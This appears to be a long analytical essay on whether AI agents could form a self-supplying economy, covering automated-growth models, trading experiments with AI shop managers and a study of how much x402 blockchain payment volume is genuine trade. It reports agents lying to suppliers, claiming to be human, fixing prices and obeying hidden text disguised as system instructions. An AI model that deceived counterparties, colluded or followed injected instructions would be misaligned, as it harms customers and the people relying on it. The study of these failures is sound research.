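In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek distinguishes two ways for machines to gain resources. They can do so within the market, because someone gives them property or because they are more productive or more patient than people, or outside it, by outwitting people or using force. He gives the computer virus as an example of the second way that already exists. A virus uses other people's machines without buying anything, so even a complete record of trade would not include it.

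National accounts don't separate machine customers from human ones either, but Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, made a first attempt. In the second quarter of 2018, American GDP was $20.4 trillion at an annual rate. He assigned consumption (68%) to humans and investment (18%) to machines, and treated government spending (17%) as shared. The shares add up to more than 100% because he leaves out the trade deficit. He warned that this split severely undercounts machines, because firms record most of what their machines absorb as intermediate spending. For the present purpose, the split also overcounts machines, because a new oven in a bread factory counts as investment although people eat the bread.

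### How fast a robot industry could copy itself

Binder applied von Neumann's method to real data. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* starts from the US government's input-output tables for 398 industries and adds one industry for robots and one for computing. It assumes that machines do all the work, technology otherwise stays the same, and there is no foreign trade. After allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, it estimates that the system could double in about 1.2 years, or in nine months if every plant ran around the clock. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows for better production methods, which reduces the central estimate to between four and eight months.

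Individual robots would pay for themselves much sooner. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labor around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the $100,000 price of the best humanoid robots and still finds a payback time under six months. The whole system would double more slowly because it also has to copy the factories, mines and power plants that support each robot.

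These are estimates of what would be physically possible after full automation. Binder assumes that automation, which is the hard part. The estimates show that modern industry's use of materials doesn't rule out a closed loop. They also leave room for human customers. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods going to people. A reader of *Part 1* wondered who would buy a car every other day in an economy that grew that fast. Another reader replied by imagining automated factories on an alien planet whose native animals sit on something the factories need. The factories could trade with the animals, trick them, push them out or kill them, and output would grow in every case.

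Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, realistic increases in the cost of mining metals take about 0.02 off an annual growth rate of 0.79. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold, but a switch to solar or nuclear power would slow growth without stopping it. However, if every owner of ore refused to sell, production of everything that needs metal would stop, even though mining is such a small share of output.

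The effect of an input that is available but limited is harder to judge. In the steel and robot example, output levels off once the mine reaches its capacity, because steel always requires the same inputs in the same proportions. Korinek's formula also allows no output without land, but adding machines to the same land always raises output a little. If land's exponent were 0.01, to match mining's 1%, the growth rate would be only about 7% lower after the stock of machines had grown a thousandfold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows, however, that while an economy with increasing returns can grow faster than exponentially when reinvestment can expand every input, a single input that it cannot expand may be enough to bring growth below exponential. How much an essential input constrains the loop thus depends on how easily machines can economise on it, which payment records do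 not show.

An essential input can be hidden even in a table with 398 industries. One commenter expected advanced computer chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital required. However, Binder had not investigated chips in detail and accepted that a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector.

Any loop of this kind would at first depend on inputs from the existing economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* considers an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of GDP each year from the existing economy. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what the United States invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. In a more detailed version that treats each industry separately, output of machinery and metals doubles within months of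 full automation, while electricity takes about four years because power plants are expensive and the country already produces a lot of power.

The simpler version also implies a path for self-supply. If the sector grows at a rate g from its own reinvestment, then after t years the fraction of its new capital that it makes itself is

1 − e^(−gt)

At g = 0.6 a year, the sector would have made 45% of its own capital after one year, 70% after two and 95% after five, whatever share of GDP it receives. If it receives 0.1% of GDP, its capital after five years would be worth only about 3% of one year's GDP. Self-supply in this model rises long before the sector is large, so a low self-supplied share would be informative even while the sector was small. However, the model leaves out mine owners, and a sector that made 95% of its own capital could still lose its supply of ore or power.

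## Experiments in which AI agents trade and run businesses

A closed loop of companies can fail commercially even when it works physically. In the steel and robot example, suppose the steel company sold its steel for $1.20 a unit while robots still cost $4. Replacing the 0.3 robots it wears out per unit would cost the full $1.20. The company would lose money on every sale and eventually close, even though the two companies together made twice what they used. A production web therefore needs agents that can find suppliers, agree on sensible prices and keep a firm solvent without people correcting them. Researchers have tested these abilities mostly in simulations, and in a few cases with real goods and money.

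### A simulated year with a vending machine

More than sixty AI models have taken *Vending-Bench 2*, a test made by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts agents in charge of businesses to study how they fail. Each model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and tries to end one simulated year with as much money as possible. Without help, it searches for wholesalers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swap the goods, others deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt.

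*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that early models often lost track of the task in the first version of the test, and that every model had some runs that failed. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or drifted into irrelevant exchanges from which they rarely recovered. The failures did not cluster around the point where a model's working memory filled up, so a bigger memory would probably not have prevented them.

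The leading models now keep working steadily through the whole year. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported averages of $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $14,428 for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5, however, made $9,235, about $2,000 less than the older Opus 5.

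Model fees for the simulated year were $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol, so Sol earned more than a hundred times what it cost to run. In Korinek's economic model, machines survive if they can cover their upkeep. Sol easily meets this condition, although the comparison sets simulated income against real fees.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's result. This gap bears on the competitive pressure in Critch's story. An owner who replaced such a manager with Astra would give up about $48,000 a year after Astra's fees, so the switch would save money only if the manager's pay were higher than that. If the manager could run ten machines equally well, the pay would have to exceed $480,000. The best score has risen by about $822 a month and would take nearly five years to reach $63,000 at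 that rate, though a linear projection of simulation scores is a weak guide that far ahead.

### Real shops and the people behind them

In 2025, Anthropic tried the same business with real snacks, having an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and additional machines in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

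Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent meant to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the boss approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. A network of automated companies could have this problem on a larger scale. If a firm's supplier, customer and manager all run on one model, they are unlikely to catch one another's mistakes.

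Throughout, people kept the business running by confirming every purchase, delivering the goods and stocking the shelves. They also stepped in when the agents agreed to lock in a January price for onions, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958, and when Claudius offered someone a security job at less than the minimum wage. Futurism reported that when Wall Street Journal reporters took over a version of the shop with a $1,000 balance, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Anthropic suspected that training models to be helpful had made them too eager to please customers. A factory that buys from other factories would face fewer pranks, but its suppliers would have much more to gain from a gullible buyer.

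Trials in 2026 have given agents more authority. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. The rent is $7,500 a month, so the $100,000 would last 13 months if spent only on rent. Andon Labs then put an agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the café's first two weeks, when curiosity about the manager may have brought in some customers. Both businesses resemble the first step of Critch's story, in which software starts to direct a company's staff. Neither has been open long enough to show whether an agent can keep a real firm solvent.

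### Agents on both sides of the deal

In all these shops, the agent's customers were people or simulations of people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market with agents on both sides, up to 100 acting for customers and 300 for businesses. The restaurants, contractors and money were invented. Each customer's agent had to find the business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. An order was worth twice its average price to the customer, but nothing if any part of it was wrong. For example, if the average price was $11 and the agent paid $10, the customer gained $12 if the restaurant had the outdoor seating they wanted and lost $10 if it didn't.

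Some models came close to the best possible outcome when the search tool gave them the three best matches, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

The largest distortion was a preference for whoever answered first. Depending on the model, agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely took the third. This complicates the prediction in *TASRA* that automated companies will prefer to deal with each other because those deals close faster. Agents with a first-offer bias would show the same preference even when their owners gained nothing from speed. A human-run bakery that replied after an hour with a better price would lose the order to software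 that replied in a second. If trade data showed agents regularly overpaying for goods they did not need quickly, bias would be the more likely explanation.

Some agents also fell for crude manipulation. A dishonest restaurant could claim fake awards, or hide text in its description disguised as a system instruction to choose it. These fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest restaurant, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. None of these models is current. Bansal and colleagues also kept the market static, so no agent could learn from a bad deal.

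Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) replaced the invented goods with people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods. This was close to agent-only trade, since agents chose and negotiated the deals on both sides and people only carried out the exchanges. Every purchase was ultimately for a person except one, in which an agent with permission to buy itself a present chose 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in its office on the agent's behalf.

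Anthropic secretly ran copies of the market in which some employees had a weaker model. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Instructions to bargain hard made no measurable difference. The employees rated both models' deals equally fair. Of the 28 who had each model once, 11 preferred what they got with the weaker one.

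Christiano expected owners to keep control of the proceeds of automated firms, but owners can only correct losses they notice. Many of these owners missed the difference even though they saw the results side by side. The stakes were low, though, and few people check a $12 purchase as carefully as shareholders check a company's accounts.

### Trade over many rounds

A week-long experiment gives agents little time to develop lasting relationships. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score. In four games that Andon Labs ran in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and xAI's Grok 4.7 $7,930. Together they made 22% less than they did when each ran alone, probably because they shared the customers and undercut each other.

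Some models respond to competition by fixing prices. Claude Opus 5 played six games in the Arena and suggested or entered a cartel in every one. Opus 5.5 never colluded, although it weighed the idea and turned it down roughly thirty times. Cartels can break quickly. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. That fits Christiano's doubt that automated firms would cooperate better than their owners do. Even a cartel that held would not show that owners had lost control, because the higher prices would enrich the owners at their customers' expense.

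Agents in the Arena have also traded inputs with each other. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a considerable markup. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Claude Mythos made a competitor dependent on it for stock and could then dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes a plan by Claude Fable 5 to do the same. This trade is the closest these experiments come to automated firms supplying one another. But the chocolate came from an outside wholesaler and went to customers who stood for people, so the trade added a middleman without making the agents any less dependent on outsiders.

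Several models deceived their suppliers as well. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. In another run it invented a cheaper quote, which the new supplier then matched. Dishonesty can be profitable, but it doesn't seem to be necessary, because Andon Labs never found Astra, the highest scorer, lying. The models also had instructions that only their bank balance at the end of the year would count, so their conduct shows how they pursue money when told to, but not whether they would pursue it otherwise.

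AI agents look weaker in more abstract market experiments. In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and either side can accept the other's offer. Human traders in such experiments usually settle near the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of AI agents converge on that price less well than human markets do.

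*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested goods whose value the buyer can't judge, such as a car repair that may not have been needed. In a single round, sellers using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 regularly offered deals that would leave buyers worse off on average, and the market often broke down. Over repeated rounds, the sellers cut their prices and the buyers returned. But the buyers paid attention mostly to price, so widespread cheating continued, and individual sellers attracted the vast majority of customers. The outcome was also lopsided in *Market-Bench* (2026), where 20 agents traded eight kinds of goods over six rounds. A few kept increasing their capital while most struggled to break even.

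Concentration alone wouldn't stop a production web, since the few successful agents could take over the others' business. Undetected cheating would do more damage in a supply chain than in a shop. A robot maker that chose steel on price alone and never noticed that it was poor quality would pass the fault on to every company that used its robots, including the steel company.

### Whether capability comes before trade

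None of the trials connected agents into a chain in which each one supplies the next.

| Trial | Where the goods came from | Who used them in the end | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated wholesalers | Simulated customers | Nothing during the run |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Simulated wholesalers, sometimes through a rival agent | Simulated customers | Nothing during the run |
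| Magentic Marketplace | Simulated businesses | Simulated customers | Nothing during the run |
| Project Deal | Employees' homes | Other employees | Stated their wishes beforehand and swapped the goods |
| Project Vend, second phase | Real suppliers | Office staff | Confirmed purchases, stocked shelves, undid mistakes |
| Luna's shop | Real suppliers | Shoppers in San Francisco | Signed the lease and worked in the shop |

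As the two columns on the right show, the trials that ran without human work used simulated money and customers, while people did some of the work in the trials with real goods. The trials are also not fully independent. Andon Labs built or helped to run four of the six, and Anthropic tested its own models in Project Deal and Project Vend, so agreement among the trials is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

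The trials can show what agents are able to do under rules set by someone else. The experimenters supplied the starting money, the customers and a place to trade, so the results cannot show that a market would form without them. The results also do not show how much authority ordinary companies will give to agents, since a start-up that exists to test AI managers has unusual reasons to put one in charge of a lease.

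Success in such tests should still come before lasting agent-only trade, because an agent that accepts bad offers or forgets its orders can keep trading only while someone covers its losses. Success need not come before a large number of machine payments. Scripts make payments too, so the total could grow quickly while agents were still failing at running shops.

On its own, though, the signal is little evidence of a production web, because agents that run a shop well are just as useful to firms that only want to cut costs. It is more helpful for interpreting an absence of agent-only trade. One hypothesis is that firms will hand their trading over to agents once the agents are good enough. As long as agents reliably lose money, nobody would expect agent-only trade, so its absence is no evidence against this hypothesis. Once agents do well, such trade might have, say, a 60% chance of appearing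 within two years if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Two years without it would then halve the odds that the hypothesis is true, reducing a 10% belief to about 5%.

Project Deal suggests that those two years have already begun for small purchases between colleagues, but there is not yet similar evidence for firms that buy materials and have to survive their own mistakes. Bansal and colleagues note that their marketplace could also simulate supply chains, with agents that both buy and sell. A year-long version with real money, in which every agent paid for its own computing out of its sales and nobody rescued those that failed, would test whether agents can survive their mistakes, the ability that Critch's companies need most.

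## How much recorded machine payment is independent trade

Payment records could show whether agents trade outside experiments, and by September 2026 the public ledgers held almost 199 million x402 settlements. Ling and colleagues traced 31.6 million of these payments to one operator's wallets, and producing them had cost that operator about $6,900. This counts against the reason that GOAT Network (2026), a blockchain company, gave for relying on payment history more than on any other data about agents, which was that "it cannot be faked cheaply".

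### Why a payment costs almost nothing to fake

When an agent buys a forecast for one cent, the facilitator pays the network fee, so the buyer spends only the cent. A buyer who also owns the receiving wallet keeps the cent and can send it again. Someone with $1 could pay themselves $1 a million times, and the ledger would record a million settlements totaling $1 million.

Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million settlements on Base and estimated their total network fees at about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent per settlement. Facilitators covered these fees to encourage real use, but about two thirds of the settlements belonged to a handful of operators. On 1 January 2026, Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each settlement. The daily count fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the series. The drop is consistent with the count having depended on free settlement,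 but some large operators were winding down at about the same time, and Ling and colleagues do not separate the two causes.

People can also profit from inflating the count. Public rankings such as x402scan order services by the number of completed payments, so a service can raise its rank by paying itself. Promoters of several crypto tokens also cite payment volume as a selling point. A rise in the raw count is therefore very weak evidence for a production web, because someone promoting a token could easily cause the same rise.

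The ledger also doesn't identify payments made by agents, although labels can suggest that it does. *Agentic payments*, documentation from the blockchain data company Dune, gives that name to a table with one row for every settlement, including those made by scripts.

The record on Base doesn't even identify which payments used x402. Each one appears as a USDC transfer that the payer signed and someone else submitted, and other services use the same kind of transfer. Ling and colleagues found that the total depends heavily on the rule used to identify x402 payments. They got $42.3 billion when they counted all the USDC sent by any address that had ever submitted such a transfer, $772 million when they counted only the signed transfers, and $44.1 million when they also required a facilitator from one of two public lists. That last step removed 94% of the value but less than 3% of the payments,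 because a small number of very large transfers made up most of the value.

### Following the money out of the wallet

Investigators of fake trading on crypto exchanges usually search for accounts that trade automatically, at regular intervals, in identical amounts, with money from a common source. An agent making real purchases can show all of these signs. For example, an agent that buys a weather forecast every hour might pay one cent each time, perhaps from a wallet that a company funded along with hundreds of others.

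Ling and colleagues therefore asked mainly whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control. In a normal purchase, the facilitator passes the money to the seller, and none of it goes back to whoever funded the buyer's wallet. If the seller's takings are then sent to that person, somebody has added a transfer that returns the money to its source.

To find such loops, the researchers mapped the settlements, the transfers that first funded each wallet, and the transfers that recipients made afterwards. They grouped wallets under one operator if the same dedicated funder had supplied them, or if their addresses shared an ending that was very unlikely to occur by chance. They did not count exchanges and other funders that serve the general public, because all the customers of an exchange would then have looked like one operator. They then sorted every settlement on Base over the 280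 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 into three tiers.

| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or pays within a cluster that no money leaves | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | Both wallets belong to one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | No known cluster contains both wallets | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

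Three wallets account for most of the fictitious tier. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27.1 million times, and then all three stopped within two seconds of one another. The tier also includes four clusters that circulated about $0.8 million, none of which reached anyone else.

The operator with the $6,900 bill, lnpay, is in the internal tier. One funder supplied 337 wallets with identical sums of $40 or $50. The wallets made 31.6 million payments totaling $415,765 to a single hub, and none to an outside seller. The hub sent $408,848 of this back to the funder. Ling and colleagues did not class the payments as fictitious because the remaining 1.7% left the cluster.

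Internal payments can have an honest purpose. For example, a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might record real purchases by moving money among its own wallets. Those transfers would still not be trade between independent parties, just as a card processor's internal bookkeeping is not a sale in a shop. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's intentions or its business outside the ledger.

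The 20.5 million unattributed payments may not be genuine either, because the researchers may have missed a link between payer and recipient. As a rough check, seven people judged the behaviour of 500 payers, and the team trained three statistical models on their judgments. By majority vote, the models classed 87.8% of the payers in this tier as behaving like manufactured traffic. Ling and colleagues leave this result out of their estimate of independent trade because it depends on people's ideas of how a fake payer behaves, and honest agents may behave the same way.

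### Between $188,000 and $20.3 million

Independent trade on Base could have been worth as much as $20.3 million, the total outside the fictitious tier, if every internal payment reflected real demand. Without the internal payments, the ceiling is $12.8 million. Only $187,861, about 0.9% of the $20.3 million, went from wallets with no known link to the seller to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue.

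The upper limit is more certain than the lower figure of $187,861, because a wallet that pays itself is not trading with anyone, whatever happens outside the ledger. Independent trade could be less than the lower figure if a seller bought from its own service with a wallet that the researchers failed to connect to it.

The lower figure probably underestimates real sales, though, because it leaves out every seller that is not in the catalogue. A data service whose customers already know its address has little reason to list itself. The catalogue is also a poor guide to which sellers make sales. In June 2026, its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Two recipients had posted 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them.

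The $12.8 million ceiling depends on whether Ling and colleagues clustered the wallets correctly. If they grouped unrelated wallets together, the internal tier is too large. They therefore recounted with only the clusters that had a second sign besides shared funding, such as money returning to the funder or most of the wallets starting on the same day. The combined share of the fictitious and internal tiers fell from 85.0% of payments to 72.4%. When they instead moved lnpay's payments out of these tiers, the share was 61.9%. So the finding that most of the count is not independent trade doesn't depend on one operator or on shared funding alone. Outsiders cannot easily check the grouping yet, because the team plans to release its data and code only on publication.

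All these limits apply to Base. Ling and colleagues also counted 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million on Solana, another blockchain, but did not sort them into tiers. They treat that count as an upper limit because Solana doesn't record the signed authorisation they used to identify payments on Base.

In the production web, the steel and robot companies used up each other's goods and made new ones. A cluster that no money leaves may resemble a small version of this, but it lacks the production. Money that travels from a funder to 337 wallets, into a hub and back to the funder need not buy anything.

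However, the same test could miss a real production web. Suppose one investor funded fifty automated companies that sold each other steel, robots and power and returned their profits to the investor. On the ledger, their payments would look internal or even fictitious. Anyone searching for a production web should therefore check whether the companies in such a cluster delivered goods to each other before excluding it.

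### How much of the rest comes from agents

Even when two unrelated parties trade, the buyer may be an ordinary script rather than an agent. In work for TRM Labs, Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share using payments on Base, Solana and Polygon from May 2025 to September 2026. Three screens reduced the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million by removing wallets that pay themselves, then bulk flows from one or two payers, and then sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers.

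These screens are cruder than the cluster test. lnpay's hub, with 337 paying wallets, would appear to pass all three, and a genuine new seller with nine customers would fail. This may partly explain why Hodge's $25.6 million is more than the $20.3 million ceiling on Base, although Hodge's figure also covers two more blockchains and a longer period.

Hodge then applied two tests for agents to the $25.6 million:

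- The permissive test accepts a payer if a facilitator submitted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and their amounts varied. This gives 7.5% of the value, or about $1.9 million.
- The strict test also requires that the pattern lasted for months and that the payer either appeared in a public registry of agents or paid more than one seller. Only 0.6%, or about $150,000, passes.

Requiring amounts to vary excludes many payers. Hodge assumes that an agent explores different services, whereas a script repeatedly pays one service the same price. But he accepts that many of today's agents may have a single purpose and so look like scripts. An agent that bought a one-cent forecast every hour would fail even the permissive test.

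The two percentages are therefore only rough limits. The true share could be above 7.5% if some independent agents use one supplier or make purchases of several dollars. It could also be below 0.6%, because a script that buys from two suppliers at changing prices for several months passes the strict test.

The registry does not settle the matter either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined it on three blockchains up to May 2026 and found that most entries were placeholders. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that pointed to at least one working service.

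TRM Labs sells blockchain monitoring, and Hodge ends by arguing that agent payments need more of it. That gives the company a reason to stress how hard it is to identify who is paying, but no obvious reason to understate the agents' share.

Both of Hodge's tests apply only to the payer. A payment can pass the strict test and still go to a firm whose staff set the price, as in the Mastercard pilot, where an agent bought images for a protein bar campaign. Ling and colleagues don't test whether sellers are agents either. The share of transactions with agents on both sides is therefore still unknown, but it must be smaller than the share of payments that agents make.

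### An active market or a busy ledger

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) read similar data more favourably. They counted 11,641,544 settlements on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or an average of 5.5 cents each. They concluded that x402 had established "an active payment market".

Jin and colleagues included a payment if a known facilitator had handled it and the ledger showed a USDC transfer with the same payer, recipient and amount. These checks confirm that money moved, but not that the payer and recipient have different owners, and a wallet that paid itself would pass. The researchers mention that they may have missed some settlements but do not discuss payments between wallets with the same owner. They also treat every recipient as a seller, which gives them 84,314 sellers, about a hundred times the number of distinct recipients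 in Coinbase's catalogue for Base.

The traffic may have become more genuine by August, because the three wallets that paid themselves had stopped long before. If the shares that Ling and colleagues found still applied, about 1.7 million of the payments, worth $186,000, would have gone to recipients outside any known cluster. These figures are only an illustration, because one large operator can change the shares by starting or stopping. Jin and colleagues are right that the protocol was active, but they don't show that most of the activity was market trade.

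### One month, three totals

In spring 2026, three sources gave different payment totals for the same 30 days. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* notes that Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the protocol's own website, x402.org. Allium, a blockchain data company, showed about $3 million. Lucas Shin, an analyst at the data company Artemis, removed wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or passed money in circles, and was left with $1.6 million.

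The choice of data source changed the total much more than the filter did. Switching from the website to Allium removed seven eighths of the total, and the filter then removed a little under half of what remained.

Levine does not explain the $24 million, but the website may have been showing an old figure. In June, Particle.news' *Coinbase's x402 Tops 100 Million Transactions on Base* still gave $24.24 million and 72.4 million payments as x402.org's totals for the latest 30 days. Yet Ling and colleagues counted an average of about 4.4 million payments on Base per 30 days from January to June. Their most recent count close to 72 million was 64.3 million, in November 2025. The three wallets were paying themselves then, so those payments may account for much of the $24 million.

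Levine is an investment partner at a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets. He stands to gain from the sector's growth, so he has little reason to understate today's trade. He uses the low figure to argue that companies are building for the volume they expect later.

A July 2026 report that Visa commissioned and paid for also uses Artemis data, according to The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026). The report puts x402's volume from launch to 21 April 2026 at $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, after removing the wash trades and tests that Artemis identified. Visa's summary describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but these totals give an average of almost 14 cents. The summary also predicts that agents will use both cards and stablecoins, which would benefit Visa because it runs a card network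 and has contributed to a newer protocol for machine payments. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a higher total from the partnership between Visa and Artemis, presumably for a longer period.

The Artemis filter seems to leave in many payments between wallets run by the same operator. Ling and colleagues found 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base. Even if all 49.5 million Solana payments were genuine, the two blockchains' total would be only 70 million, about 40 million fewer than Artemis counted after filtering. Payments on other blockchains are unlikely to account for the difference, since Base and Solana carry nearly all the traffic. The difference in dollars is much smaller, because internal payments are mostly tiny.

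Chainalysis, which sells blockchain-tracing software, published its own count in June 2026. crypto.news gives the total in its headline, *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, and Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* calls all of the payments "agentic transactions". But 85% of the payments that Ling and colleagues examined on Base were fictitious or internal, so the total must include a great many such payments.

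Chainalysis also found that payments above $1 grew from about 49% of the value to about 95% by early 2026, and read this as use spreading beyond small experiments. But larger payments are not necessarily more genuine. In the data from Ling and colleagues, fictitious payments averaged 82 cents, unattributed payments 63 cents, and internal payments 9 cents.

Another widely cited total comes from Keyrock, a crypto trading firm with a business interest in the sector. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, repeats Keyrock's figure of $73 million over 176 million transactions from May 2025 to April 2026, and attributes all the transactions to AI agents. Hodge found only $52.7 million over a period five months longer, so Keyrock probably included more kinds of payment.

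By contrast, totals based on lists of known facilitators agree closely. Ling and colleagues found $53.2 million on Base and Solana together, within about 1% of Hodge's total, although the two studies cover different periods. Estimates of independent trade differ mainly because studies exclude different payments from these totals.

### Counts from August 2026

The number of payments rose again over the summer, but their value stayed small. Cryptopolitan, a crypto news outlet, reported 8.7 million x402 transfers in the week of 17 August, up from under one million a week in March. The August transfers were worth $367,950, or about four cents each.

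Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted $2.6 billion in payments of the same technical form on five blockchains in August. Almost 90% of that money went through a single contract that moves tokens between blockchains. What Bitquery calls agents on Base and Polygon made about 12.8 million payments, 70% of the number counted, but these totaled only about $57,000, an average of less than half a cent each.

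Jin and colleagues had found almost as many payments in the previous month, on Base alone, but those payments were worth eleven times as much. The most likely reason is that a few larger payments, which Bitquery may not have attributed to agents, made up most of the value. Attributing the remaining payments to agents is still an assumption, because the ledger does not show whether an agent made them. Later in the year, PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto's Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) also cautioned that the scale of autonomous commerce is harder to establish than payment counts suggest.

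The table lists the main estimates, roughly from the loosest filter to the strictest. They cover different periods and blockchains, so the rows are not steps in a single calculation.

| What the estimate includes | Source | Blockchains and period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments of the same technical form | Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |
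| All signed USDC transfers | Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to June 2026 | 140.3 million | $772 million |
| Payments through known facilitators | Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Payments through known facilitators | Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Payments through known facilitators | Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
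| Payments left after three screens | Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | Not given | $25.6 million |
| Everything except fictitious payments | Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to June 2026 | 107.7 million | $20.3 million |
| Payments left after removing wash trades and tests | Visa | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
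| Payments left after removing wash trades | Levine | 30 days, spring 2026 | Not given | $1.6 million |
| Payments outside any known cluster | Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to June 2026 | 20.5 million | $12.8 million |
| Screened payments that may come from agents | Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | Not given | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |
| Unattributed payments to services in the catalogue | Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to June 2026 | Not given | $0.19 million |

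## Who pays whom, and what kind of growth it was

The records on Base allow for at most $20 million of independent trade, and even that much could come from sellers that never buy from one another. A self-supplying economy needs firms that both sell and buy, so that money flows from each seller to its suppliers and eventually back. The public ledger shows whether money circulates this way better than it shows what anyone bought, because it records the payer and recipient of every payment.

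### Five firms, drawn two ways

Take five automated firms: a mine, a steel mill, a robot maker, a power company and a computing company. In the first drawing, the other four pay the computing company for processing time, and there are no other payments. This is a star. In the second drawing, a web, each firm buys from two others:

- The mine buys robots and power.
- The steel mill buys ore and power.
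- The robot maker buys steel and computing.
- The power company buys steel and robots.
- The computing company buys power and robots.

A dollar can now return to the company that spent it. The mine pays the robot maker, which pays the computing company, which pays the power company, which pays the steel mill, which pays the mine.

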